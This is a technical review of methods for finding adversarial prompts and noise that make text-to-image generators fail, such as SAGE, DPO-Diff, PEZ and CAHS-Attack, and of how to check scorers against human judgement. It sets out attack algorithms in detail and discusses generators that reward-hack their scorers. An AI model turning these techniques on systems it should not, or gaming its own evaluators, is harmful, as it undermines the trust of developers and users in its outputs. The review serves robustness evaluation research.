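$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + r\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_\tau L)$$

Here $L$ rises as a group of image classifiers becomes less confident that the requested object is in the image. The step size is $\alpha$, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape dead ends. The result is a vector, which SAGE must still convert into a real word.

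Step 5 is in the region where Wang and colleagues found weak gradients. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ probably explains why SAGE still worked. It keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so a tiny gradient moves the embedding as far as a huge one.

The starting noise is harder to handle than the text. Text enters at every step, so there's always a nearby place to take its gradient, but the noise enters only once, at the far end. SAGE looks for a small change $d_z$ that makes the picture fail when added to the starting noise. To get a gradient for $d_z$, Liu and colleagues added a temporary connection that mixes a little of it directly into the half-finished picture $z_t$ at step 20:

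$$z_t^{*}=0.9\,z_t+0.1\,d_z$$

The gradient can now travel from the picture back to step 20 and from there directly to $d_z$. The program then applies the same change to the starting noise, assuming that a change that harms the picture when made at step 20 will also harm it when made at the start. When the search ends, the program removes the connection between step 20 and $d_z$ and makes the final picture without it.

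Liu and colleagues checked whether the connection was degrading the pictures. They compared 256,000 pairs of pictures, one made with the connection and one without, and the classifier's top category differed in only 0.02% of pairs. But the gradient through the connection could still point the wrong way for the starting noise.

The better evidence is that the method works. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed a failure in 80.7% of SAGE's searches over the starting noise, which used an approximate gradient, against 12.5% for a standard attack that traced the full gradient through the whole process. By Liu and colleagues' statistical tests, 75.0% of the standard attack's finds were outliers that the sampler would hardly ever draw, compared with 12.7% of SAGE's. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the full gradient, since half-precision arithmetic can make a vanishing gradient worse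 by rounding very small numbers to zero.

They also moved the connection to other steps and ran 100 searches at each.

| Step with the connection | Success by the classifiers | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% |
| 10 | 100% | 74% |
| 20 | 100% | 76% |
| 30 | 100% | 75% |
| 40 | 86% | 78% |

Liu and colleagues see this as a trade-off. Gradients from the last few steps tend to change a picture's style but leave the object's outline, which fools classifiers more than people, while gradients from much earlier steps start to vanish. The drop to 86% at step 40 supports the point about vanishing gradients. The differences in the right-hand column are small for 100 searches, and chance could account for most of them.

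### Newer generators and shorter routes

FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching, a close relative of the older diffusion method. Training mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ now running from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity $v=\epsilon-x_0$, which is the direction from the picture to the noise. The one-step estimate becomes simpler:

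$$\hat x_0=x_t-t\,v$$

Substituting the definitions of $x_t$ and $v$ gives back $x_0$ exactly, so again the only error comes from the network's prediction.

LeapAlign uses this estimate but scores the real picture. It runs the full process without gradients, picks two random points $k$ and $j$ along the way, and builds a short route with one leap from $k$ to $j$ and another from $j$ to the end. Each leap lands slightly off the true path, so the program adds a correction:

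$$x_0=\hat x_0+\text{stopgrad}(x_0-\hat x_0)$$

The program treats the term in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. If the real value is 2 and the leap gives 2.1, the program adds a fixed $-0.1$. The scorer then gets the real picture, while the gradient goes back through the two leaps.

The gradient is still approximate, because it describes a route the picture didn't take. Wang, Niu and colleagues found that training could collapse when the correction became very large. Two of the three methods in their FlowBP family avoid the correction by replaying every step of the original process. Most steps use stored values and only a few carry gradients, so the replay ends on exactly the same picture. The third, FlowBP-Lagrange, keeps the leaps but uses several velocities in each one so that it lands closer.

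These methods change a generator's weights rather than the prompt, so they don't find adversarial prompts. But they give an idea of how much worse the results are with a crude gradient. Wang, Niu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev with several of them, using a preference score called HPSv2.1 as the training target. They also ran GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

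| Method | What it scores | Steps with gradients | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | – | – | 0.302 | 63.3 |
| ReFL | An estimate | One late step | 0.393 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV | An estimate | The last step | 0.390 | 68.3 |
| LeapAlign | The finished picture | Two, anywhere | 0.406 | 67.4 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange | The finished picture | Several, anywhere | 0.413 | 69.9 |

ReFL, the method that DPO-Diff's shortcut resembles, achieved about 82% of the best improvement in the preference score but only 41% of the best improvement on GenEval. GenEval comes much closer to measuring faithfulness, which is what matters for adversarial prompts, so the shortcut may lose more there. ReFL's neglect of the early steps may not be the reason, though, because DRaFT-LV takes its gradient from the very last step and still did better on GenEval than LeapAlign. Liang and colleagues' own experiments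 favour LeapAlign more clearly, but they trained on GenEval-style prompts.

Generators that need only one or a few steps avoid most of the problem. *ReNO* (2024) passes the gradient of a score back through a one-step generator to the starting noise, then adjusts the noise to improve the picture. It needs no estimate, because the first prediction is already the finished picture. The gradient could be passed back to the text in the same way. *IPGO* (2025) sends gradients to the text side, where it trains a few extra vectors placed before and after the prompt's own vectors, also to improve pictures.

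A search for failures could run either of these with the sign reversed, but the results would apply to that particular generator. Liang and colleagues say that few-step models still fall short of multi-step ones in quality and in how well they follow prompts, so a prompt that breaks a one-step model might work in the full version and would need checking there.

### Searching without making a picture

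Zhuang and colleagues, who left the denoising network out of their search, reasoned that CLIP's text encoder overreacts to small changes in its input, and that a large enough change in its output would spoil the picture whatever happened afterwards. With $E$ for the text encoder, $x$ for the original prompt and $x'$ for the same prompt with five extra characters, their objective is

$$\min_{x'}\;\cos\bigl(E(x),\,E(x')\bigr)$$

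Zhuang and colleagues tried three search methods. The greedy search picked the five characters that lowered the cosine similarity most. The genetic algorithm used 20 candidates per generation for 50 generations, so the encoder had to process about 1,000 short texts. The third method followed the gradient for 100 steps. That gradient passes only through the text encoder, which avoids the problems caused by long chains of denoising steps.

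They also tried to make one object disappear while the rest of the picture stayed the same. For the prompt "A snake and a young man", they asked ChatGPT for ten simple scenes that ended with "and a young man", then removed those words from each scene and recorded how the encoder's output changed. They kept only the dimensions of the output that moved in the same direction for all ten scenes, as their threshold of 0.9 required. A dimension unrelated to the man would do this by chance about once in 512 times. The search then minimised the cosine over the remaining dimensions.

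The table shows the average CLIP similarity over the 20 test prompts for pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4. The middle column shows the pictures' similarity to the original prompt, and the right-hand column shows their similarity to the object that should disappear.

| Five characters chosen by | Whole prompt | Object to erase |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.277 | 0.229 |
| Random choice | 0.271 | 0.223 |
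| Greedy search | 0.255 | 0.204 |
| Gradient | 0.226 | 0.189 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0.203 | 0.186 |

Random characters at the end of a prompt did almost nothing, so the damage comes from the search. The encoder's output clearly predicts a good deal about the picture. The later *CAHS-Attack* (2025), which searches without gradients, also attributes the weaknesses of Stable Diffusion largely to the CLIP text encoder.

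The savings are enormous compared with the older attack that needed 10,000 queries, each of them a full run of denoising.

But a prompt's text vectors can change a lot with little effect on the picture, and a fairly small change can ruin it. Liu and colleagues found such a small change when they used SAGE to search for a single token embedding to add to "A photo of a cat". Stable Diffusion always drew a car from the new prompt, even though the prompt's CLIP similarity to the original (0.742) was higher than its similarity to "A photo of a car" (0.546). A search for the lowest similarity would tend to pass over a prompt like this for one further from the original. Liu and colleagues conclude that their token attacks the denoising process. That may go too far, because CLIP similarity compares one summary vector per prompt, while the denoising network receives a separate vector for every token,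 and those may have changed more.

A search through the encoder alone also can't find failures that depend on the starting noise, since the text vectors are identical for every seed. It can't distinguish a prompt that fails once in ten pictures from one that fails nearly every time. It takes little compute to produce candidate prompts this way, but someone still has to generate the pictures to find out which prompts fail.

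## How does a gradient pick real words, and does it beat searching without one?

A gradient shows which way to move a token embedding to make the picture worse, but the new position rarely matches a real word. A CLIP text encoder has roughly 50,000 token embeddings, spread thinly across a space with hundreds of dimensions. Moving the vector for "small" a little puts it between words, where no typed prompt can produce it.

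It's safer to involve real words during the search than to optimise the vectors freely and swap each for its nearest word at the end. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which that final swap badly damaged prompts for language models. It also found that free vectors can fail even before the swap. The experiment searched for eight vectors that CLIP would match to a given picture, then used them as a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same text encoder. For pictures from the web, the new images had an average similarity of 0.408 to the originals, compared with 0.697 when the search had to use real tokens.

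Suppose the prompt is "A small dog sleeps on a sofa", and the search may replace "small" with "little" or "tiny". To keep the arithmetic simple, each embedding has only two numbers: "small" is (1, 0), "little" is (1, 1) and "tiny" is (0, 1). The original prompt has a CLIP loss of 0.77, which the attack tries to raise. These numbers are invented, but real searches use the same calculations.

### Blending the candidates

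DPO-Diff puts off the choice of a word. It replaces the embedding of "small" with a weighted blend of all three candidates and uses the gradient to adjust the weights. This is the Gumbel-softmax method:

$$\tilde e=\sum_i p_i\,e_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\bigl((\ell_i+g_i)/\eta\bigr)}{\sum_j\exp\bigl((\ell_j+g_j)/\eta\bigr)}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of candidate $i$, and $p_i$ is its weight. The search adjusts the logit $\ell_i$, $g_i$ is random noise, and the temperature $\eta$ controls how evenly the formula spreads the weights.

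DPO-Diff starts the original word with a logit of 1 and its synonyms with 0. Without noise and with $\eta=1$, the logits (1, 0, 0) give weights of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so the blended embedding is (0.79, 0.42). The program scores a picture made from this blend and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the three logits. If a larger share of "tiny" would make the picture worse, the logit for "tiny" goes up. Once the logits reach (0, 0, 2), the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and the blend is mostly "tiny".

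The noise makes the search try other blends. Each $g_i$ is $-\log(-\log u)$, where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Adding noise of (0.2, 1.5, −0.3) to the starting logits gives weights of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09, so "little" briefly has the largest weight.

The program also uses the same kind of noise to turn the final logits into a prompt. It adds fresh noise to each logit and picks the word with the highest total. The probability of picking each word equals its noise-free weight at $\eta=1$, so logits of (0, 0, 2) produce "tiny" in about 79% of draws.

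Wang and colleagues write $\log\alpha_i$ instead of $\ell_i$ in their formula and start $\alpha$ at 1 and 0. Taken literally, this would exclude the synonyms, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. They presumably mean that the logits start at 1 and 0.

The drawback is that the program scores a blend of words, which nobody can type as a prompt. A lower temperature $\eta$ would bring the blend closer to a single word, but DPO-Diff keeps $\eta$ at 1 and limits the logits to between 0 and 3. With six options for a word, the top word therefore gets at most 80% of the weight when no noise is added. A picture made from four fifths "tiny" and one fifth other words may not look like one made from "tiny" alone.

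### Snapping to the nearest word

A program could instead move the embedding of "small" and snap it to the nearest word after every step. Suppose the gradient of the loss at "small" is (−0.02, 0.03), and the program adds it to the embedding. The result is (0.98, 0.03), and the nearest word is still "small". Snapping returns the embedding to (1, 0), so the next step is identical and the word never changes. A larger step might reach a different word, but it could also jump past good candidates, so these methods need careful tuning.

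PEZ, the method of Wen and colleagues, fixes this by keeping two versions of each embedding. One moves freely, and the other is its nearest real token. The program computes the gradient at the real token but applies it to the free version, so small movements add up:

1. Find the token nearest to the free embedding.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with that token in the prompt.
3. Move the free embedding along the gradient, without snapping it.
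4. Repeat, and return a prompt of real tokens at the end.

In the example, the gradient stays the same as long as "small" is the nearest token. After 17 steps, the free embedding reaches (0.66, 0.51), which is closer to "little" than to "small", so the program computes a new gradient at "little" and continues from there.

Wen and colleagues borrowed the idea from the training of neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. They tested PEZ on finding a prompt for a given picture. With eight tokens and pictures from the web, it scored 0.697, slightly more than the 0.689 and 0.688 scored by two methods that snap at every step. Its clearer advantage was reliability. PEZ worked with step sizes from 0.001 to 100, while the other two did little better than random prompts when the steps were small.

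Nothing in PEZ favours grammar or meaning. One of its prompts was "thankfully aviator doge appreciates managed managed fundraising pricing". A search for adversarial prompts in the strict sense would need to limit the tokens that PEZ can snap to. Wen and colleagues did something similar by restricting PEZ to a bank of keywords, which slightly improved the results.

### Estimating every swap at once

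Another method leaves the embedding where it is and uses the gradient to estimate what each swap would do. For a swap from word $a$ to word $b$, the estimate is

$$\Delta L\approx\nabla_e L\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

This assumes the loss changes at a constant rate between the two words. With the same gradient of (−0.02, 0.03), moving from "small" to "little" changes the embedding by (0, 1), so the estimated rise in loss is 0.03. Moving to "tiny" changes it by (−1, 1), so the estimated rise is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05. The ranking is "tiny", "little", "small". PEZ would have tried "little" first with the same gradient, because it takes the first word the path comes near.

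*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack text classifiers. The attack needed only one forward and one backward pass through the network to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. Without a gradient, it would have had to run the classifier once for each swap. It mainly changed single characters. In one news story, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence).

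The attack combined several changes using beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions and extends each of them. The gradient clearly helped here, since the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts and did far better than random character changes.

The gradient helped much less once the changes had to preserve meaning. To attack a classifier of film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced a word with another only if the two had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they didn't replace very common words. They found only 41 adversarial examples, about 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. A gradient can rank the permitted words, but it can't help if none of them makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

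The estimate can also be wrong, because replacing a word is a large jump and the loss may curve along the way. In the example, the estimated new loss is 0.82 for "tiny" and 0.80 for "little", but the true values might be 0.78 and 0.81. Greedy coordinate gradient, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for attacks on language models, therefore uses the estimate only to make a shortlist of swaps for each position. It then draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, computes the real loss for each, and keeps the best.

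Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, applied this to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 to find a string of extra tokens that would make the model draw a different object. They also tried a version that swaps several tokens at once. They shortlisted five tokens per position and tested 512 prompts in each of 100 rounds, or 51,200 in all. Testing that many was practical because they compared only the encoder's outputs and made no pictures during the search.

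### SAGE lets a language model propose the words

SAGE, from Liu and colleagues, also has to produce readable English, so it takes its candidates from the language model LLaMA. It builds the prompt one word at a time:

1. Start with "A photo of a cat" and ask LLaMA for at least 100 words that could come next.
2. Add two new embeddings to the prompt, one for the next word and one for the word after it.
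3. Adjust both for up to 100 rounds so that the classifiers become less sure there's a cat in the picture. A small extra term draws the first embedding towards its nearest candidate.
4. Add the candidate nearest to the first embedding to the prompt, and discard the second embedding.
5. Repeat with the longer prompt until the sentence is complete or the program has added ten words.

The second embedding lets SAGE account for a word's effect on the next one. A word may do no harm by itself yet make the next word much more damaging, and a search that scored each word separately would miss this. Liu and colleagues found that using the second embedding worked better than optimising one word at a time.

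Unlike PEZ, SAGE turns the embedding into a word only at the end of each round of optimisation. The extra term should bring the embedding closer to that of a real word, but the chosen word can still behave differently from the embedding it replaces. Greedy coordinate gradient would test the other candidate words at this point by generating images from them, but SAGE doesn't.

The choice of language model mainly affected readability. Liu and colleagues replaced LLaMA with GPT-2 or T5 and ran 256 searches with each. People judged 57% to 61% of the searches successful for all three models when the prompts didn't have to make sense. When they did, the success rate was 56% for LLaMA and 48% and 49% for the other two.

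### Evolution after the gradient

After 20 rounds of adjusting logits, DPO-Diff stops using gradients and starts an evolutionary search. The program draws 20 prompts from the learned weights, makes pictures from them, and keeps the ten with the best scores, which for an attack means the highest losses. It then creates new prompts by mutation, which gives each word a 10% chance of changing to another candidate, and by crossover, which combines two prompts. For example, crossing "A tiny dog sleeps on a couch" with "A little dog naps on a sofa" could produce "A tiny dog naps on a sofa". After two generations, the program selects the prompt with the best score.

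Unlike the gradient stage, this stage scores finished pictures made from real words, and it can improve one word while keeping the rest. Random draws from the learned weights are bad at keeping the rest. Even if the top choice for each position in a ten-word prompt had a weight of 80%, only about 11% of draws would contain all ten top choices.

Wang and colleagues compared four searches on 30 prompts, with four random seeds each:

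- random search;
- evolution alone;
- gradients alone, with random draws from the learned weights at the end;
- gradients followed by evolution.

Gradient search beat evolutionary search when the program could evaluate only a few prompts, but it soon stopped improving. With more evaluations, evolutionary search overtook it. Combining the two worked best overall, which makes sense because the gradient gives evolutionary search a better starting population than random synonyms would.

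The comparison was probably fair on running time. Wang and colleagues treated the time for the backward pass as negligible beside a full run of 50 denoising steps. But the comparison didn't account for the memory a gradient takes or the need for the model's weights. The test was also small, with only a handful of candidates for each word. Evolutionary search can explore so few options fairly well without a gradient, so it might take longer to catch up if there were thousands of words to choose from.

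### SAGE against a greedy search

Liu and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy search that used the same template and language model but no gradient. For each new word, the search tried all 100 of LLaMA's suggestions and kept the one that made an image classifier least confident that the image showed the requested object.

| Generator | Greedy search | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 6.4% | 59.8% |
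| DeepFloyd | 3.5% | 52.1% |

The figures are the shares of searches that people judged successful. DeepFloyd is a generator with a T5 text encoder. By a rough count, the two methods had similar budgets. The greedy search tries 100 words up to ten times, which takes about 1,000 pictures if it makes one for each candidate. SAGE runs up to 100 rounds for each of ten words, which also takes about 1,000 pictures, plus the backward passes.

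The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the gradient doesn't explain all of it. SAGE used a group of classifiers that Liu and colleagues had designed to be hard to fool, while the greedy search used a single vision transformer. Choosing the lowest of 100 scores from one classifier is likely to pick out that classifier's mistakes. The greedy search also considered one word at a time, so it could easily miss a word that was harmless on its own but would have made a later word damaging.

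A fairer test would give the greedy search the same classifiers and let it try pairs of words. Searching pairs would take much more compute, because 100 options for each of two words make 10,000 combinations. SAGE can adjust both embeddings with a single gradient, so the gradient may help most with pairs.

### Searches that use no gradient

In Zhuang and colleagues' experiment with five added characters, by contrast, the genetic algorithm did more damage than the gradient search. It also tried far more candidates, which was practical because testing each one only required running the text encoder.

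*CAHS-Attack* (November 2025) extends this approach. It also looks for a prompt whose CLIP vector is as far as possible from the original's, using two searches in a row. First, a genetic algorithm changes three characters within the prompt. In each generation, it either replaces a changed character with a different one or restores it and changes a character somewhere else, so three characters are always changed.

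A Monte Carlo tree search then adds three characters to the end. Each branch of the tree is a possible next character. The program follows the branches with the lowest average similarity so far, adds a new character, and fills the remaining places at random to estimate how good the result could be. It also saves the best string found so far, in case a rare good string is on a branch with a poor average.

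The paper compares this method with two other gradient-based attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ATM, by Du and colleagues, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which is a standard attack. The table gives the average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt, so lower numbers mean more damage. The table also includes tests of the method's separate parts.

| Search | Gradient? | Short prompts | Long prompts |
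|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| PGD | Yes | 0.263 | 0.325 |
| ATM | Yes | 0.269 | 0.331 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search | No | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| Tree search alone | No | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| Changed characters alone | No | 0.163 | 0.256 |
| Changed characters plus "###" | No | 0.160 | 0.257 |
| Complete CAHS-Attack | No | 0.149 | 0.253 |

Nearly all of this effect comes from changing characters inside the prompt, so the result is weaker evidence for searching without gradients than it first appears. On short prompts, those changes alone lower the similarity to 0.163, and the complete method lowers it only to 0.149. The tree search on its own does about as well as Zhuang and colleagues' genetic search, which also adds characters at the end of the prompt. On long prompts, adding "###" to the changed prompt works almost as well as searching for the three best characters.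 The tree search makes more difference to another measure in the paper, which compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones.

CAHS-Attack probably wins because it is allowed to change the class name itself. The short prompts were just "A photo of" and the name of a class, and changing three characters can erase a word like "cat". A picture with no cat would then be a reasonable response. The paper relies on automatic measures, which don't test whether a person could still read the request.

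The gradient-based attacks also did suspiciously badly. On long prompts, both slightly *raised* the similarity, although ATM had usually succeeded on long prompts in Du and colleagues' own tests. Because the rival methods had no effect, the comparison can't show much about gradients. CAHS-Attack does show that a program can do serious damage using only the encoder's outputs. The paper calls this a black-box attack, but a user of a commercial generator usually can't see those outputs either.

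### A direct comparison of the optimisers

Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, made a more careful comparison. They generated pictures from 100 user-written prompts with Stable Diffusion 2.1, then had each method try to recover a prompt from the picture alone. The optimisers all searched for text that CLIP would match to the picture. The results may not carry over to attacks, because the goal here was to find a good prompt, but both tasks involve the same problem of choosing among discrete tokens.

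Greedy coordinate gradient did about as well as random search. Both tested 512 single-token swaps per step and kept the best. The only difference was that random search picked its swaps without a gradient. Both came close to their best results within about 25 steps and then improved very slowly. Williams and colleagues could not explain why the gradient made so little difference. Perhaps the straight-line estimate is too crude for such large jumps, and most of the improvement comes from testing 512 swaps, however they are picked.

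PEZ improved more slowly, but its final prompts produced pictures closer to the originals. It also used much less compute, with one forward and one backward pass per step, while greedy coordinate gradient tested about 1.5 million prompts over the full 3,000 steps. In this experiment, the gradient helped only the method that followed it over many small steps.

These rankings depend on the task. Zou and colleagues had found the opposite on language models, where greedy coordinate gradient worked and PEZ didn't.

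The best prompts came from BLIP-2 and PRISM, neither of which optimises tokens. BLIP-2 is a model that writes captions for pictures. In PRISM, GPT-4o mini proposes a prompt, looks at the resulting picture, and revises the prompt. In the table, a lower distance means that a method's pictures are more like those from the original prompts.

| Method | Distance between sets of pictures (FID) | Similarity to the original text |
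|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 262 | 0.440 |
| BLIP-2 | 270 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280 | 0.346 |

New pictures made from the original prompts had a distance of 210, so even PRISM did noticeably worse than the original prompts. PRISM tried only about 30 prompts per picture, in six parallel runs of five rounds.

All of the optimisers succeeded at their own task, finding text that CLIP scored as a better match for the picture than the prompt that had produced it. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity is a poor substitute for testing a prompt with the generator. A stronger search may just get better at exploiting errors in the score, and an attack that relies on CLIP runs the same risk.

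Limiting the search to plausible language seems to help. Williams and colleagues tested AutoDAN, which builds a prompt word by word and ranks candidates for the next token by a gradient plus, optionally, their probability under GPT-2. With GPT-2, its prompts produced pictures nearly as close to the originals as the captioner's did, but without it they did no better than those from random search. The candidate lists in DPO-Diff and SAGE may help similarly by keeping the search away from strings that are good or bad only according to the scorer.

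### When is a gradient worth its cost?

A gradient saves the most time when each test requires a picture. A ten-word prompt with five synonyms per word has 50 possible single swaps. Testing them all takes 50 pictures, or 2,500 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion. DPO-Diff's shortcut gradient adjusts the weights for all ten words together and needs about 25 to 35 steps per round. Its 20 rounds take around 600 steps, about the time it takes to make 12 pictures.

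How a method uses its gradient also affects how many pictures it needs. Greedy coordinate gradient would need 512 pictures for every step if it scored pictures directly, which Williams and colleagues consider prohibitive. DPO-Diff blends candidates and SAGE moves embeddings, so each needs only one picture per round. Both work with a limited list of words, and DPO-Diff then checks real prompts before it chooses one.

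When the program scores only the text encoder's output, each test takes so little compute that a genetic or random search may do just as well. Such a search is also easier to write and needs less memory. Results from Zhuang and colleagues and from Williams and colleagues support starting with one, though PEZ is worth trying if the weights are available.

A gradient can't be computed without the model's weights, but Wang and colleagues point out that DPO-Diff's evolutionary stage can run alone on a model that only returns pictures. Their test suggests that this stage would eventually find prompts as good as those from gradients alone, but only after generating more pictures.

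## How do we know that the image generator failed, and not the scorer or the prompt?

Every search described so far ends with a prompt and a bad score. The generator may have failed to draw what the prompt described, but the score could also be a false alarm. The scorer may have failed to detect a cat that is clearly in the image, the new wording may describe something else, or the image may be wrong only because of the random seed. Each kind of false alarm needs a different test.

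### Why a search finds the scorer's mistakes

Suppose a generator fails in 3% of its pictures, and a scorer misjudges 5% of both good and bad pictures. Out of 1,000 pictures, the scorer rejects about 28 of the 30 real failures and about 48 of the 970 good ones. Only 37% of the pictures it rejects are real failures, even though it judges 95% of all pictures correctly.

A search makes this worse because it keeps whichever change worsens the score most, whether that change removes the cat from the image or only confuses the scorer. The same worry comes up when people train generators to get higher scores. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites a hypothesis that training methods with direct access to a scorer's gradient are more likely to exploit the scorer's errors.

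When Liu and colleagues ran the standard attack on the starting noise, the classifiers counted 64.3% of the searches as successes, but people confirmed success in only 12.5% of the searches. About four in five of the apparent successes were therefore false alarms.

### SAGE's group of classifiers

SAGE judges each picture with several models, including an ordinary vision transformer, the object detector Detectron2, and DAT, a classifier that copes well with corrupted pictures. Liu and colleagues found that this group still made too many mistakes when the style of a picture changed drastically, and that adversarial noise could still fool it. They therefore trained another classifier on edge maps, which show a picture's outlines without its colours and textures, so that it has to recognise a cat, for example, by its shape.

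The models' answers add up to one score:

$$D(I)=\sum_{i=1}^{q}\bigl(1-2P_i(I)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the number of models, and $P_i(I)$ is the probability that model $i$ assigns to the requested object in picture $I$. A model that is certain there's no cat adds 1, and a model that is certain there is one adds −1. If one of four models overlooks the cat and the other three are sure of it, the total is −2, so the search still has a long way to go. (Taken literally, this formula has the wrong sign for SAGE's update rule and would make the search look for more cat. The main text of the paper describes $D$ as a sum of the probabilities, which gives the right sign.)

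The edge classifier greatly reduced false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran 40 searches without it and 40 with it, and people confirmed the failures in 13 (32.5%) and 31 (77.5%) of them, respectively. The original group already contained strong models, yet about two thirds of the failures it found were false alarms. Adding a model that relies on different features evidently helped more than having several models that all rely too much on texture.

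Even robust classifiers fail on some images. When Liu and colleagues searched for pictures of a specific wrong category, they got distorted images that people couldn't recognise but two classifiers labelled with high confidence. One image had a white texture with black spots, a distinctive feature of Dalmatians.

The group of classifiers also misses real failures because it only checks whether the requested object is there. Stable Diffusion 2.1 tends to turn "a cat drawing a flower" into a drawing of a cat and a flower. In one set of these pictures, people rejected 95% and the classifiers rejected 6%. Over all of SAGE's successful prompts for this model, the average failure rate was 67.5% as judged by people and 45.4% as judged by the classifiers.

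The human ratings seem fairly reliable. Three people scored each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt, and an average of at least 3 counted as correct. For 76.2% of the pictures, all three gave the same score or one differed by a single point (a variance of 0.222 or less).

### How often do automatic judges agree with people?

People can't check every picture in a large experiment. Shahgir and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion replace one object with another. They had three people label 200 pictures, took the majority's answer as correct, and compared several automatic judges with it. The three-class test sorted pictures by whether they matched only the original text, only the target text, or neither, while the two-class test sorted them only by whether the attack had succeeded.

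| Judge | Accuracy, three classes | Accuracy, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| CLIP | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CLIP-336 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 are vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a picture. Shahgir and colleagues used them to check whether each picture matched a caption. CLIP did poorly at this even with the most favourable cut-off they could find. It was also less independent of the attack, which manipulated the output of a CLIP text encoder.

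They used InstructBLIP to check the pictures in the full experiment and called an attack successful if at least three of its five pictures matched the target. If all five pictures showed the same thing and InstructBLIP's errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 98% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other and may cause InstructBLIP to make the same error.

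Many newer scorers break the prompt into questions, an approach that *TIFA* (2023) introduced. A language model writes questions such as "Is there a cat?" and "Is the cat black?", a second model answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of correct answers. *TIFA* identifies mistakes by the answering model as a major concern.

AI judges now answer questions about pictures fairly accurately. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotator on 93.0% of the questions and Qwen3.5-27B on 91.9%. If a picture has no cat, the paper's method automatically fails the question about the cat's colour, so the image gets no credit for details of a missing object.

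An accuracy of 93% is good enough to compare generators over hundreds of prompts, but it's less convincing for a single picture. Each picture had about 18 questions, and if errors are independent, the scorer's chance of answering all 18 correctly is $0.93^{18}$, or about 27%. Some kinds of request are also harder to judge. *Imag-Eval* (2026) reports that a question-answering model rarely agreed with people more than 70% of the time about a picture's "cohesiveness", and *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of a recent scorer struggling with negation and counting.

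A scorer can also become less useful as generators improve. GenEval (2023) checks pictures with an object detector, a colour classifier and geometric rules. According to the abstract of *GenEval 2*, GenEval's scores agreed well with human judgement at release but have since drifted far from it. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) cites a test in which people accepted 96.7% of the pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while GenEval passed only 82.1%. If both figures describe the same pictures, at least four fifths of the failures GenEval reported were false alarms.

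*EPIC* (2026) found almost the same share for a different system, though it used a model instead of people to review the pictures. GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had marked as failures and accepted 190 of them (83.7%). The drift can happen even if the scorer doesn't change, because real failures become rarer as generators improve, and a constant number of scoring mistakes then makes up a larger share of the failures it reports.

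### What happens when a program optimises for the judge?

A scorer's agreement on ordinary pictures is weak evidence of how well it will judge pictures once a program optimises for its score. Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro to get higher scores from one scorer at a time. The scorers were the preference model HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and a vision-language model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt.

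Training with HPS produced garish colours and made the generator worse at showing the right objects. Training with either of the other two scorers improved the match with the prompt but made the pictures less attractive. Combining HPS with the detector worked better, but under every setting the generator still produced errors such as duplicated limbs and impossible tennis rackets.

Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with such defects. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, little better than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Neither could reliably spot these defects, which helps explain why combining them wasn't enough. SAGE's edge classifier, by contrast, added information that the rest of its group tended not to use.

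Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to score higher on HPSv3, a newer preference model. Its HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but its faithfulness fell by about 14%. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some scorers encourage unrequested garbled text.

These training experiments push a score up, so the scorer's errors are bad pictures that pass, whereas an attack pushes it down and the errors are good pictures that fail. The two kinds of error may not be equally common, so SAGE's human checks are better evidence about attacks than any training result.

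### When the new prompt asks for something else

An attack can also succeed by changing what the prompt asks for. DPO-Diff changed "Berlin" to "Metropolis", which is also the title of a silent film. A still from that film would be a reasonable response to "A cinematic shot from Metropolis".

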